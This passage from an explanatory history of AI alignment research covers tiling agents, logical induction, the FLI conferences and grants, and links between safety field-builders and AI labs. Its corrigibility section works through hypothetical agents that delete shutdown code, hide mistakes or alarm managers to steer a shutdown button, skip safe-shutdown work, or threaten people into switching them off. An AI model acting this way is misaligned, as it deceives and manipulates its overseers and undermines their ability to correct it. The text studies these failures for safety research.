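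The simplest remedy is to give the successor a weaker system. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. A planner that uses *T*₅ can approve a successor that uses *T*₄. After five replacements, the machine uses *T*₀ and can't approve another successor of this kind. Each new version can also prove less than the one before it, even though the machine is meant to improve itself.

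Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) worked on this obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, with help from workshop participants. They described several partial remedies, including the "infinite waterfall", which uses an endless sequence of systems, each weaker than the one before. The machine can always build another successor, but each successor is unable to prove something its predecessor could.

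Benja Fallenstein's idea of parametric polymorphism lets the planner and its successor use the same rule. Roughly, the planner proves that the firm will stay solvent for the next κ steps, without learning the value of κ. After taking one step, it needs to trust its successor for only κ − 1 more. According to a comment on *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, such an agent can always approve another like itself. However, Fallenstein found that in one version the agents still lose mathematical strength.

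*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act. The planner then only has to accept particular conclusions, which is easier than approving in advance everything the successor might conclude. But the planner is still responsible for every action, and this gives up much of the benefit of a faster machine.

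Other researchers looked for a partial form of trust that would still be useful. Some added a limited form of self-reference to HOL, a program that checks proofs, to show that the approach could work in practice. According to project documents published by Open Philanthropy, the researchers' next attempt ran into many practical problems. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief lead to contradictions when agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid this.

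People change their minds and trust their later judgement without being able to prove that it will be sound. Steinhardt argued that brains are robust because no single part makes the decisions. Yudkowsky replied that people hardly modify themselves at all. Another defender of MIRI's work imagined a copy of a human mind running on a computer and changing itself a billion times. If each change had a one-in-a-billion chance of going badly wrong, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%.

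This is a good argument for wanting something better than ordinary human judgement, but a weaker one for studying machines that act only on proofs. A machine that can act without a proof will not face the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, although its makers would still need some reason to believe its successors are safe.

### Paying a machine to ignore its off switch

Self-modification also makes an off switch harder to build. An engineer could add code that shuts the planner down when someone presses a button, but a planner that can rewrite itself has a reason to delete that code, because the planner would save more money without it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* concludes that the planner's goals have to favor keeping the shutdown code. Otherwise the planner would treat the code as a fault.

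*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An intelligent enough AI would take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong wanted to make the AI value the explosion exactly as much as success, so that it would have no reason to interfere. According to Arbital, this was the first technical proposal for solving any part of corrigibility.

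Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, developed this idea for an agent with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. They listed five things that a good utility function should do:

1. Make the agent shut down when someone presses the button.
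2. Give it no reason to stop people from pressing the button.
3. Give it no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. Make sure that any agents or software it creates will also shut down on command.
5. Otherwise, make it pursue its normal goal.

The agent acts, sees whether anyone has pressed the shutdown button, then acts again. Its makers have written a function *U*ₙ for normal work and a function *U*ₛ that rewards shutting down. They could simply tell the agent to use *U*ₛ if someone presses the button and *U*ₙ otherwise.

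An invented example with the planner shows why this fails. Suppose honest work is worth 100 if nobody presses the button, and the managers have a 50% chance of pressing it. The planner could instead hide its mistakes, which reduces this chance to 10%, or alarm the managers on purpose, which raises it to 90%. Either trick takes time and reduces the value of its work to 90. The table gives the expected utility of each choice.

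| First action | Shutdown worth 20 | Shutdown worth 200 | With the correction, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 60 | 150 | **100** |
| Hide mistakes | **83** | 101 | 90 |
| Alarm the managers | 27 | **189** | 90 |

The planner hides its mistakes to avoid being shut down if shutting down is worth 20, and alarms the managers so that they press the button if it is worth 200. *A pedagogical guide to corrigibility* points out that this behavior is not specific to buttons, since a gambler will also accept slightly smaller prizes in exchange for a good enough chance of winning the big one.

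Making shutdown worth 100 would work in this example, but the right number changes with the planner's circumstances. If the firm then won a contract that raised the value of honest work to 500, the planner would again have a reason to avoid shutdown. The makers can't predict all such changes, so Soares and colleagues added a correction, *f*, that the agent recalculates for each action it considers:

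- If nobody presses the button, *U* = *U*ₙ.
- If someone presses the button, *U* = *U*ₛ + *f*.
- *f* = (expected *U*ₙ if nobody presses it) − (expected *U*ₛ if someone does).

Suppose again that shutting down is worth 20. If the planner works honestly, *f* is 100 − 20 = 80, which brings the total reward for shutting down to 20 + 80 = 100, the same as for carrying on. If it hides its mistakes, *f* is 90 − 20 = 70, and it gets 90 whether or not anyone presses the button, which is 10 less than it gets by working honestly. When shutting down is worth 200, *f* is negative and cancels the extra reward, so the planner gains nothing by alarming the managers either.

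This works for any numbers, because the correction replaces the expected *U*ₛ with the expected *U*ₙ, so the chance that someone presses the button no longer affects the total. Before it knows whether anyone has pressed the button, the agent chooses as if it were certain that nobody will. If someone does press it, *f* is by then a fixed number that the agent's next action can't change, so the agent follows *U*ₛ and shuts down.

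### Where the correction fails

Soares and colleagues then showed that the corrected function fails the fourth requirement. They imagined an agent writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent could make the machines stop safely when someone presses the button, but this would take a little extra work.

Suppose the extra work lowers normal utility from 100 to 99. With it, a shutdown is worth 20. Without it, the machines keep running after the shutdown and cause a disaster worth −1,000. The corrected utilities are:

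- **With the extra work:** *f* = 99 − 20 = 79, and a shutdown is worth 20 + 79 = 99.
- **Without it:** *f* = 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, and a shutdown is worth −1,000 + 1,100 = 100.

The agent skips the extra work because the correction fully compensates it for the disaster, however bad the disaster is. For the same reason, the agent would not make even a tiny sacrifice to keep its shutdown code when it rewrites itself.

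The correction can also give the agent a reason to press the button. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the expected *U*ₙ if the button stays unpressed is 10. The correction gives the agent the same amount, on average, when the arm presses the button, so the agent builds the arm even though it has no effect on the coin.

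An agent that can't reach the button might do something worse and commit itself to destructive behaviour whenever it gets bad news, so that its makers will shut it down. If it expected people to press the button after good news, it would have a reason to change those people.

Soares and colleagues thought this second failure might be fixable, perhaps by having the agent consider what would happen if the button stayed unpressed, without treating the unpressed button as evidence about the coin. The first failure looked harder to fix because it comes from the compensation itself. Another version, by Armstrong, avoids the first failure but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, so it takes bad gambles.

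Even with a perfect correction, somebody would still have to write *U*ₛ. An agent halfway through constructing a building may endanger people if it stops all its machines at once, but it would have to stay active for days to take down what it has built first. It is also unclear how much effort the agent should spend on keeping itself easy to shut down. An agent willing to spend any amount might check its shutdown code forever and do nothing else.

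Two simpler solutions had already failed. Penalizing deception does not work well, because the agent still benefits from misleading its makers and will look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compared this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. Making the agent uncertain about its goal does not necessarily help either. An agent that is still learning what satisfies people might discover that drugs do, and then resist anyone who tries to stop it from handing them out.

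A reader of the pedagogical guide defended a version of the second idea. If a machine knows its estimate of human values may be wrong, a shutdown command is useful evidence of a mistake, as long as the machine didn't cause the command. The reader admitted that this works only until the machine is certain it understands human values better than people do.

Arbital describes an attempt that treats the chance of a button press as fixed, at 25% for example, whatever the agent does. The agent then gains nothing by trying to change this chance. But it can buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as if it now had a 75% chance of winning.

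Armstrong and Laurent Orseau had more success with an easier problem. They showed that a common type of learning program, the Q-learner, doesn't learn to avoid interruptions, because it judges each situation by the best action it could take next and ignores the chance that someone will interrupt it. But they assumed the program couldn't modify itself, which leaves out much of what made the problem difficult.

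*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes making shutdown the machine's final goal. If such a machine escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. The 2015 paper warned that a machine like this might threaten people to make them shut it down, but *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this danger is not so serious.

The 2015 result is useful mainly as a warning. Its agent takes only two actions and knows all the probabilities, and the proposed solution still fails. A real machine that maximises expected utility would face the same difficulties and others. No theorem in the paper addresses whether people would build machines that maximise an explicit utility function.

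### Probabilities for mathematical statements

A planner that relies only on proofs cannot judge whether a statement is true until it finds a proof. Mathematicians can form reasonable beliefs without one. Many believe the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by two, although nobody has proved it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, tried to work out what makes such beliefs reasonable.

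Ordinary probability theory is little help, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from any other mathematical truth, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of the sum, but someone who hasn't calculated the digit can't be.

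Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities each day, while a slower process proves theorems. The statements can be about prime numbers, the output of a computer program that takes years to run, or the algorithm's own probabilities.

The probability the algorithm gives a statement is also the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the probability is 30%, traders can buy or sell the share for 30 cents. The algorithm meets the "logical induction criterion" if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount of money. A strategy is efficient if its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

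For example, suppose the algorithm keeps giving a 30% probability to statements that distant digits of π are 7s. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader could sell a share in each statement for 30 cents and pay out an average of 10 cents. The trader would gain an average of 20 cents per share, with no limit on the total. An algorithm that meets the criterion can't allow unlimited gains, so its prices for such statements must approach 10 cents unless there is some quick way to predict the digits.

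To build the algorithm, Garrabrant and colleagues combined all the efficient traders into one, adding more of them each day, and set prices at which the combined trader could not make unlimited profits. They had collected 17 requirements for good reasoning about mathematics, many of them from earlier philosophers. They designed the algorithm to meet only two: a computer can run it, and traders can't exploit it in practice. Ten others followed from these, including one relevant to the Löbian obstacle, that the algorithm learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones without running into the paradoxes of self-reference. This is possible because the algorithm needs only high probabilities, whereas the planner needed a proof.

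The algorithm doesn't settle whether the planner should switch on its successor, because it only forms beliefs and doesn't choose actions. It is also far too slow to use, and most of its good properties hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that might be. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". If the firm needed to know by Friday whether the successor was safe, it couldn't direct the algorithm's computation to that question.

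## The case for building a research community first

In the middle of 2014, fewer than five people in the world worked full-time on aligning AI, according to MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015). The figure comes from Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, who was about to start a fundraiser. It looks slightly low, since Yudkowsky, two new mathematicians at MIRI, and Armstrong and Dewey at FHI already make five. Still, no research agenda gets far with so few people, and some of those who worried about superintelligence concluded that they first needed to find more researchers.

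One argument for building a community first is that it can produce more research than working on the problem directly. If an organiser gives up a year of research to hold a meeting, and the meeting persuades three people to work on the problem for five years each, the field loses one year of research and gains fifteen. It also matters whether AI researchers are persuaded, because they will build any superintelligence that gets built, and they probably won't use a safety method they have never heard of or think is silly. Young researchers take a risk by choosing a subject that senior colleagues laugh at, so field-builders wanted famous professors to take the subject seriously in public.

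Recruiting first still requires some research. Sandberg describes field-building as convincing other researchers that a topic deserves study, showing that they can make progress on it, writing agendas, founding organisations and helping to direct money. Someone has to make progress before anyone can show that it is possible. MIRI wrote the overview papers on its mathematical agenda to prepare for a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and without them the guests would have had less to read about what they might do. So the defensible version of this view is that most of the next effort should go into recruiting once a few people have an agenda.

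### From public talks to academic conferences

The earliest of these meetings were for the public. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University in 2006, with speakers including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The Summits became annual, and by 2013 Singularity University, a teaching organisation in California, had taken them over. MIRI recalled that year that the Summits had introduced thousands of people to its ideas and brought it many new contacts, but it doubted that more publicity would achieve much. In 2015 Soares traced much of the field's momentum to conversations at "early summits or on blogs". Both judgements could be right if the first few Summits reached most of the people who were ready to be interested.

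FHI wanted to attract academics. Its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks brought together people who studied very different disasters, with AI as one subject among several. Sandberg considers the conference, its workshops and the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* an important step towards an academic community concerned with risks to humanity's future. An FHI associate also started a network to give banks and insurers scientific advice on risk. These efforts didn't recruit many AI researchers, but that wasn't their purpose.

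The Winter Intelligence conference of January 2011 was FHI's first meeting explicitly about AI, and it took place as the institute was making AI a main subject. The guests who heard Hassabis speak and read Bostrom's early manuscript were among the first outsiders to see the argument of *Superintelligence*. For the second conference, in December 2012, FHI sought out the people who were trying to build general AI. Oxford hosted their regular conference that year, AGI-12, and FHI followed it with its own conference on the impacts of AGI, so researchers who had come to present designs could stay to hear what might go wrong with them.

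In September 2013, FHI hosted a conference in Oxford on the philosophy and theory of AI. The philosopher Daniel Dennett attended, and Stuart Russell gave the keynote address. Russell is a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, so his interest could make the subject respectable in a way that FHI and MIRI could not on their own. He may already have been interested before the conference, as keynote speakers usually are, but it gave him an audience of philosophers and computer scientists who took the subject seriously. He helped organise the Puerto Rico conference sixteen months later, and by July 2015 he was an official research adviser to MIRI.

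### Eighty guests in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), co-founded by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, was less than a year old when it held its first conference, in San Juan, from 2 to 5 January 2015. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven organisers, including Russell, research leaders from Google and Microsoft, and all three founders of DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, supported the conference, as did FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge.

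FLI invited about 80 people and kept journalists out. Nobody could share another guest's talk or remarks without permission, and the conference wasn't public knowledge until it was over, as the LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI* noted at the time. This left a well-known professor freer to wonder aloud whether machines might escape human control, without reading a sensational news story about it the next day.

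The participants listed in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) include professors of machine learning, economists, lawyers, an investor and a manager from Google's public policy team. Several were still students, among them Paul Christiano, Owain Evans and Viktoriya Krakovna, who all went on to careers in alignment research. MIRI and FHI sent many of their staff, and Musk was a speaker.

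Superintelligence took up little of the programme. After a morning of review talks, the guests spent one three-hour session on each of four topics: AI and jobs, how and when people might create human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. The organisers asked speakers on human-level AI to leave questions about a machine's goals until later that afternoon, when Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman spoke about an intelligence explosion. Both full days also had more than two hours of free time and small discussions on the beach. An economist or a specialist in self-driving cars could therefore attend without endorsing Yudkowsky's views.

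It seems to have worked. Soares wrote that he had expected to argue about whether smarter machines were dangerous at all, but people quickly agreed that there was a lot to do. In *2015*, a review of the year for FLI, Conn (2015) reported that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference and that almost every guest had signed an open letter by its end. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the conference's success, and the organisers had chosen the guests. But thousands of people who had not been in San Juan signed the letter too, including research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft.

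The signatures are weaker evidence than they look that researchers had come to take superintelligence seriously, because the letter only called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", so that they do what people want. Somebody who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could honestly sign that. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* explained that FLI wasn't trying to stop AI research. Tallinn compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket, where the first challenge is acceleration and steering matters once the rocket picks up speed. People who accept that comparison have already agreed to building advanced AI.

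This was probably a worthwhile compromise in 2015, because few AI researchers would have signed a stronger letter. But it meant the new community included people who wanted safer superintelligence, people who wanted more reliable software, and people who mainly wanted AI to succeed. In 2023 FLI itself called for an immediate pause in the most advanced AI research.

### How the money was spent

Musk announced a $10 million gift to FLI within days of the letter. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He was probably worried before the letter, since he was already one of CSER's advisers, as CSER (2015) mentioned in its own announcement, and had spoken at the conference. The letter more likely showed him that serious researchers were available to fund. The gift is therefore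 only partial evidence for the field-builders' hope that respectability would attract money.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) planned to spend about $6 million on a first round of grants. Its call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), used much stronger language than the letter, stating that creating human-level or superhuman AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. The call excluded work that only made AI more capable and gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then. Applicants didn't need earlier publications on safety because FLI wanted to attract newcomers.

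The process was quick for academic funding. Researchers sent a summary of a few hundred words by 1 March, and FLI's reviewers invited some of them to submit full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the proposals, a panel ranked them in late June, and FLI announced the winners on 1 July. It funded 37 of the nearly 300 teams that had applied.

Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists the winners. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for the Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI strategy. That was about a fifth of the money, which matches the share FLI had expected to spend on policy. The smaller grants show how far the subject had spread:

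- Christiano proposed systems that act as a human operator would have acted if somebody had asked, which might combine the safety of close supervision with the speed of an independent machine.
- Evans wanted to work out people's preferences from their choices without assuming that they choose well. A system that watches someone procrastinate shouldn't conclude that they value procrastination.
- Thomas Dietterich, president of the main American AI society, wanted systems to notice when they face something their designers never anticipated, and then to act cautiously or ask for help.
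- Baum received money to draw fault trees of the ways in which superintelligence might be built and go wrong.
- Fallenstein's project continued MIRI's mathematical work.

Musk's donation required FLI to spend $2 million in each of three years, according to Open Philanthropy. Most applicants wanted the same amount every year, so funding any short project would leave part of the budget unspent. For example, if one-year projects took $500,000 in the first year, the three-year projects could have only $1.5 million a year, or $4.5 million in total, leaving $1 million of the $6 million unspent. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which paid for more projects and made it possible to include short ones. It also persuaded several applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

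Open Philanthropy's account includes several criticisms. FLI was asking Open Philanthropy for money while also telling it how good the proposals were, and FLI's figures led it to expect more very strong proposals than it found. The call had offered project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, but FLI later told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong teams at leading institutions dropped out between the rounds, perhaps because fifteen pages was a lot to write for so little money. Deep learning, the technique behind every leading AI system today, was underrepresented among the winners.

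### Did the grants create new research?

The earlier calculation, in which one year of organising produces fifteen years of research, assumes that the recruits would otherwise have done something else and now work on the right problem. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) is the best evidence on both points. Dewey had helped FLI run the competition and was working for Open Philanthropy by then, so the update is not an independent assessment, but it contains more doubts than most funders publish about their own grants.

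| Projects | Open Philanthropy's impression in 2017 |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising enough that it might have paid for them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the competition |
| 6 | Policy and strategy projects, at least some of which would probably have happened anyway |
| 8 | Projects by people in the effective altruism community, who would quite likely have done something similar anyway |
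| 2 | Rationality training and a summer programme, both probably valuable |

If these groups don't overlap, they cover 29 of the 37 projects, and only the first two groups, with 13 projects in total, look like clear successes for field-building. Dewey had little confidence in these judgements because nobody had studied the projects in depth.

The update also raises a more general worry that some academics may have described research they were going to do anyway as safety research. This is a risk of paying people to enter a field with a vague boundary, and small grants increase it. Many of the projects had about $60,000 a year, which is less than one graduate student costs. A professor can't start a new line of research with that, but can easily add a paragraph about safety to existing work.

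By April 2017, the grant holders had reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. These figures include relabelled work, so they can't settle the question. The indirect effects may have been larger. The National Science Foundation, the main American funder of academic computer science, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and he then argued for wording similar to FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Academic conferences that had ignored the subject began to hold sessions on it. MIRI ran a summer programme for mathematicians and computer scientists. *2015 in review* (Malo 2016) reports that the response to Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference led MIRI to think it could afford to hire faster than it had planned.

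### From Asilomar to Singapore

The next conference was about agreeing on rules. FLI held it in January 2017 at Asilomar on the Californian coast, where biologists had met in 1975 to limit the risks of genetic engineering. According to CSER (2017), all three of its founders gave talks or sat on panels. Representatives of FHI and the Leverhulme Centre also attended. Ten months earlier, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In the slides for his talk, Bostrom traced how Lee went in a few months from expecting to win by a near landslide to feeling powerless.

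The slides also show how much the technical work had diversified since MIRI's agenda. Bostrom listed eleven research topics, from corrigibility to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a system misread them. For the period after "openness for now", he wanted the leading groups to coordinate, or ideally pool, their research and to make credible promises to share the benefits.

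The discussions produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, whose signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the most cited researchers in deep learning. The principles went further than the 2015 letter. One was that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another was that superintelligence should serve all of humanity rather than one state or organisation. The principles may have influenced later government statements, such as the one adopted by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But they had no enforcement mechanism, so a company that signed them could still race its competitors without breaking a legally binding agreement.

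FLI returned to Puerto Rico in January 2019 to discuss general AI. CSER said the subject had changed because new groups were already working on the safety of present and near-future systems, which let the organisers look further ahead. In four years the community had grown enough to divide up its work.

By 2025, governments were holding similar meetings. The Singapore meeting that April, which produced the first Singapore Consensus, had more than 100 participants, only slightly more than the Puerto Rico meeting in 2015. Tegmark took part, according to SCAI's *Max Tegmark* (2025). The two meetings differed mainly in host and subject. A government convened the one in Singapore, while a new charity and a few wealthy supporters had organised Puerto Rico. The Singapore participants wrote about technical research and left out policy, whereas economists and lawyers had filled half of the main sessions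 in Puerto Rico. The researchers in Singapore also took for granted that the problem deserved serious attention, which people were still debating in 2015.

The second Singapore meeting, in May 2026, kept the same host and basic purpose, but its participants could draw on real incidents, whereas the Puerto Rico guests had only arguments and predictions. Other meetings are open to more researchers. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, led by Russell, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, with a call for papers like an ordinary academic society's.

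Field-building has succeeded by its own standard. The subject is respectable, AI researchers work on it, and governments pay for meetings about it. Whether field-building has made superintelligence safer depends on what else it produced.

### Did field-building help start the race?

The most serious charge against the field-builders is that they helped to create the companies now racing to build superintelligence. Telling ambitious engineers and investors that superintelligence could soon be the most important invention in history warns them, but it also gives them a reason to build it. Those who believe it is coming and doubt everyone else's judgement may decide to build it first.

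DeepMind has the oldest links. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010, the year they founded the company with Mustafa Suleyman. Through the Summit they met Peter Thiel, a major donor to the Singularity Institute, who became one of DeepMind's first investors. Tallinn also invested. The Puerto Rico conference could not have contributed to DeepMind's founding, because by then the company was four years old and belonged to Google.

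The timing is more suggestive for OpenAI, which Musk, Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and others announced in December 2015, eleven months after Puerto Rico. Musk and Sutskever are in the conference photograph, and Sutskever spoke at an FLI dinner in San Francisco that June. Altman isn't in the photograph, but MIRI counted him among the prominent readers of *Superintelligence*. In a May 2015 email to Musk, later made public through a lawsuit, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

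In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted nobody to build superintelligence. But Altman co-founded OpenAI, so his remark deserves some weight as evidence of why it exists.

Anthropic came directly out of this community, with a founder and an early investor who had both come through institutions that field-builders set up or supported. Dario Amodei discussed strategy with MIRI, advised Open Philanthropy, and sat on the review panel for the 2015 grants. He argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round; ten advanced, and four received money. He later worked at OpenAI, left, and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first large investment round.

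These links show that field-builders influenced who started the companies and who paid for them. It is much harder to say what would have happened without the field-builders. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on theoretical models of superintelligent machines before DeepMind existed, so he didn't need a conference to interest him in the subject. People who believe in general AI are likely both to attend meetings about it and to found companies to build it, so the meetings may not have caused the companies to be founded. Without prompting from FHI or MIRI, Google employed the researchers who in 2017 published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

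GCRI's surveys of AGI projects can support either side. Most of the projects did nothing visible about safety, so people start them without encouragement from the community that worries about the dangers. But the two most important projects, DeepMind and OpenAI, both had links to that community. That could be because its money and contacts made a difference, or because the most capable founders took both the possibilities and the dangers more seriously than others did.

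Defenders of field-building add that this contact has made the companies more careful. For example, Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, who had both been in Puerto Rico, worked together on interruptible learning programs, and Orseau did so at DeepMind. The 2025 list of safety researchers also has fewer people at Meta, which had weaker links to the early community, than at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. But the list's company figures are rough, and people who worry about safety choose to work at companies that already share that worry. The head of AI research at Facebook, now Meta, signed the 2015 letter, so signing it seems to have predicted little about how many safety researchers a company would later employ.

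The two parts of the defence are also in tension. If a few conferences and advisers had enough influence to make these companies noticeably more careful, they probably had enough to affect whether and when the companies started. Both claims could still be true, since a company's culture may be easier to change than an industry's direction, but each needs its own evidence.

Starting a careful company can also increase the danger. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, more teams usually mean more danger. A founder who starts a safer laboratory hopes to win or to set an example, but rivals see another competitor. In *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, a Bloomberg Businessweek article reprinted by Magzter, FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre recalled the friendly atmosphere at the Puerto Rico conference. "What there wasn't then was giant companies competing with one another," he said.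 DeepMind already belonged to a giant company, but it had no rival of similar strength until people from the conference's circle helped to set one up.

Records from the companies' early years could show how much the links mattered. Thiel's and Tallinn's money made little difference if DeepMind had other investors ready in 2010, but it may have let the company start years earlier if many had refused. Letters and emails from the time are better evidence than memories, because founders who now face criticism, or want credit, have reasons to remember their motives selectively. Altman's email, for example, suggests that concern about AI and rivalry with Google were part of the same argument before OpenAI existed.

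To find out whether contact makes companies safer, one would look for decisions that hurt their business, such as giving up a contract or a lead over a rival. Publishing safety papers and hiring safety staff are weaker evidence because they also help a company's reputation. In a modest example from 2018, Google's executives promised not to renew a contract with the Pentagon after employees revolted. However, the New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) describes the deal as worth very little to the company, and the employees objected to military work, not to superintelligence. A fair test would compare a company with strong links to the early community and one without them, under the same danger and commercial pressure, to see whether only the first held back.

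On present evidence, a race of some kind would probably have started without the field-builders, because the main techniques and the commercial interest came from elsewhere. That argument is weaker for the particular companies in the race. Anthropic is hard to imagine without the people, money and ideas that field-builders brought together, and OpenAI might well have started later or under different leaders.

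## The case for working on the systems that exist

MIRI's mathematicians studied idealised machines because nobody had built the dangerous ones yet. Some critics thought this made the work premature. Others agreed that superintelligence might be dangerous but wanted researchers to study the AI systems engineers were already building, because experiments on those systems could show that an idea was wrong.

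### Overpopulation on Mars and Google Maps

Andrew Ng, who compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars, gave two reasons for thinking superintelligence was far away. In Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said that translation programs had read more English and Chinese than anyone could in a lifetime, yet still translated far worse than people who had read a fraction as much. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he added that almost all the value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled. If he was right, a dangerous superintelligence would depend on methods nobody had invented, and safety researchers could only guess at its weaknesses.

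Ng also thought the worry did harm. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported his view that hype about evil AI was covering up a more serious problem, the loss of jobs. After AI had improved, he still called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*.

The translation example is out of date because language models now translate well, though they still need far more text than a person does. But one part of Ng's complaint still applies, which is that someone who designs sewers for a Martian city today can't find out whether the design is any good.

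Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, had a similar worry. When Tallinn suggested developing tripwires but admitted that nobody knew how soon anyone would need them, Karnofsky replied, "That's exactly my issue though" (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011).

A year later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky criticised MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he could, but it only displays them and leaves the decision to the driver. He had already sketched such a tool for Tallinn in a few lines of code. The program predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome and reports the best action. A cost-cutting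 planner of this kind would list "use the suppliers' servers", and a manager would reject it.

Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, thought Karnofsky was wrong about tools but conceded that the institute had never clearly answered his point in writing. Yudkowsky then wrote *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, where he described Karnofsky's proposal as a kind of oracle that makes plans and doesn't modify itself.

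The sketch has two weaknesses. Tallinn thought the prediction step hid too much of the difficulty. A route fits on a screen, but a plan to reorganise a company might have ten thousand steps, and the program would have to identify which consequences the managers care about before it could warn them. The sketch is also easy to turn into an agent, because a programmer only has to replace the instruction to report the best action with one to carry it out.

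Karnofsky changed his mind, though not mainly because of these weaknesses. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had assumed the many experts who didn't seem worried had good reasons, and that the difference between tools and agents was a strong candidate for one. After getting to know AI researchers better, seeing how they received *Superintelligence* and hearing about the Puerto Rico conference, he decided that no existing field had the relevant expertise. He also became less insistent on feedback, the chance to try something, see how it goes and adjust. He still valued it highly, but he had concluded from history that people sometimes achieve a lot by reasoning alone.

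### Christiano's proposal

Paul Christiano told people who thought the work was premature that researchers might already know roughly what the dangerous machine would look like. He had started with MIRI's kind of mathematics and was finishing a doctorate at Berkeley. According to an interview by Filan (2021), he later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team and by 2021 was a researcher at the Alignment Research Center.

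In November 2016, Christiano proposed that researchers focus on "prosaic AGI", a machine that can do what people do but involves no fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Engineers would build it by scaling up known methods, most likely reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to increase a numerical reward.

He imagined such a program running a company for profit. The company might sell cheaper goods than its rivals, but it might also manipulate people and influence governments. The shareholders would benefit only while they controlled the program's hardware and reward. Engineers knew how to reward the program for making a profit, but not for doing what the shareholders would want.

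Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%, which he thought was enough to make it the largest focus of alignment research. He thought AI was more likely to be prosaic if it arrived soon, and guessed that an hour of safety work might matter ten times as much in that case. Even if AGI required a new principle of intelligence, the resulting system would probably still use many known techniques.

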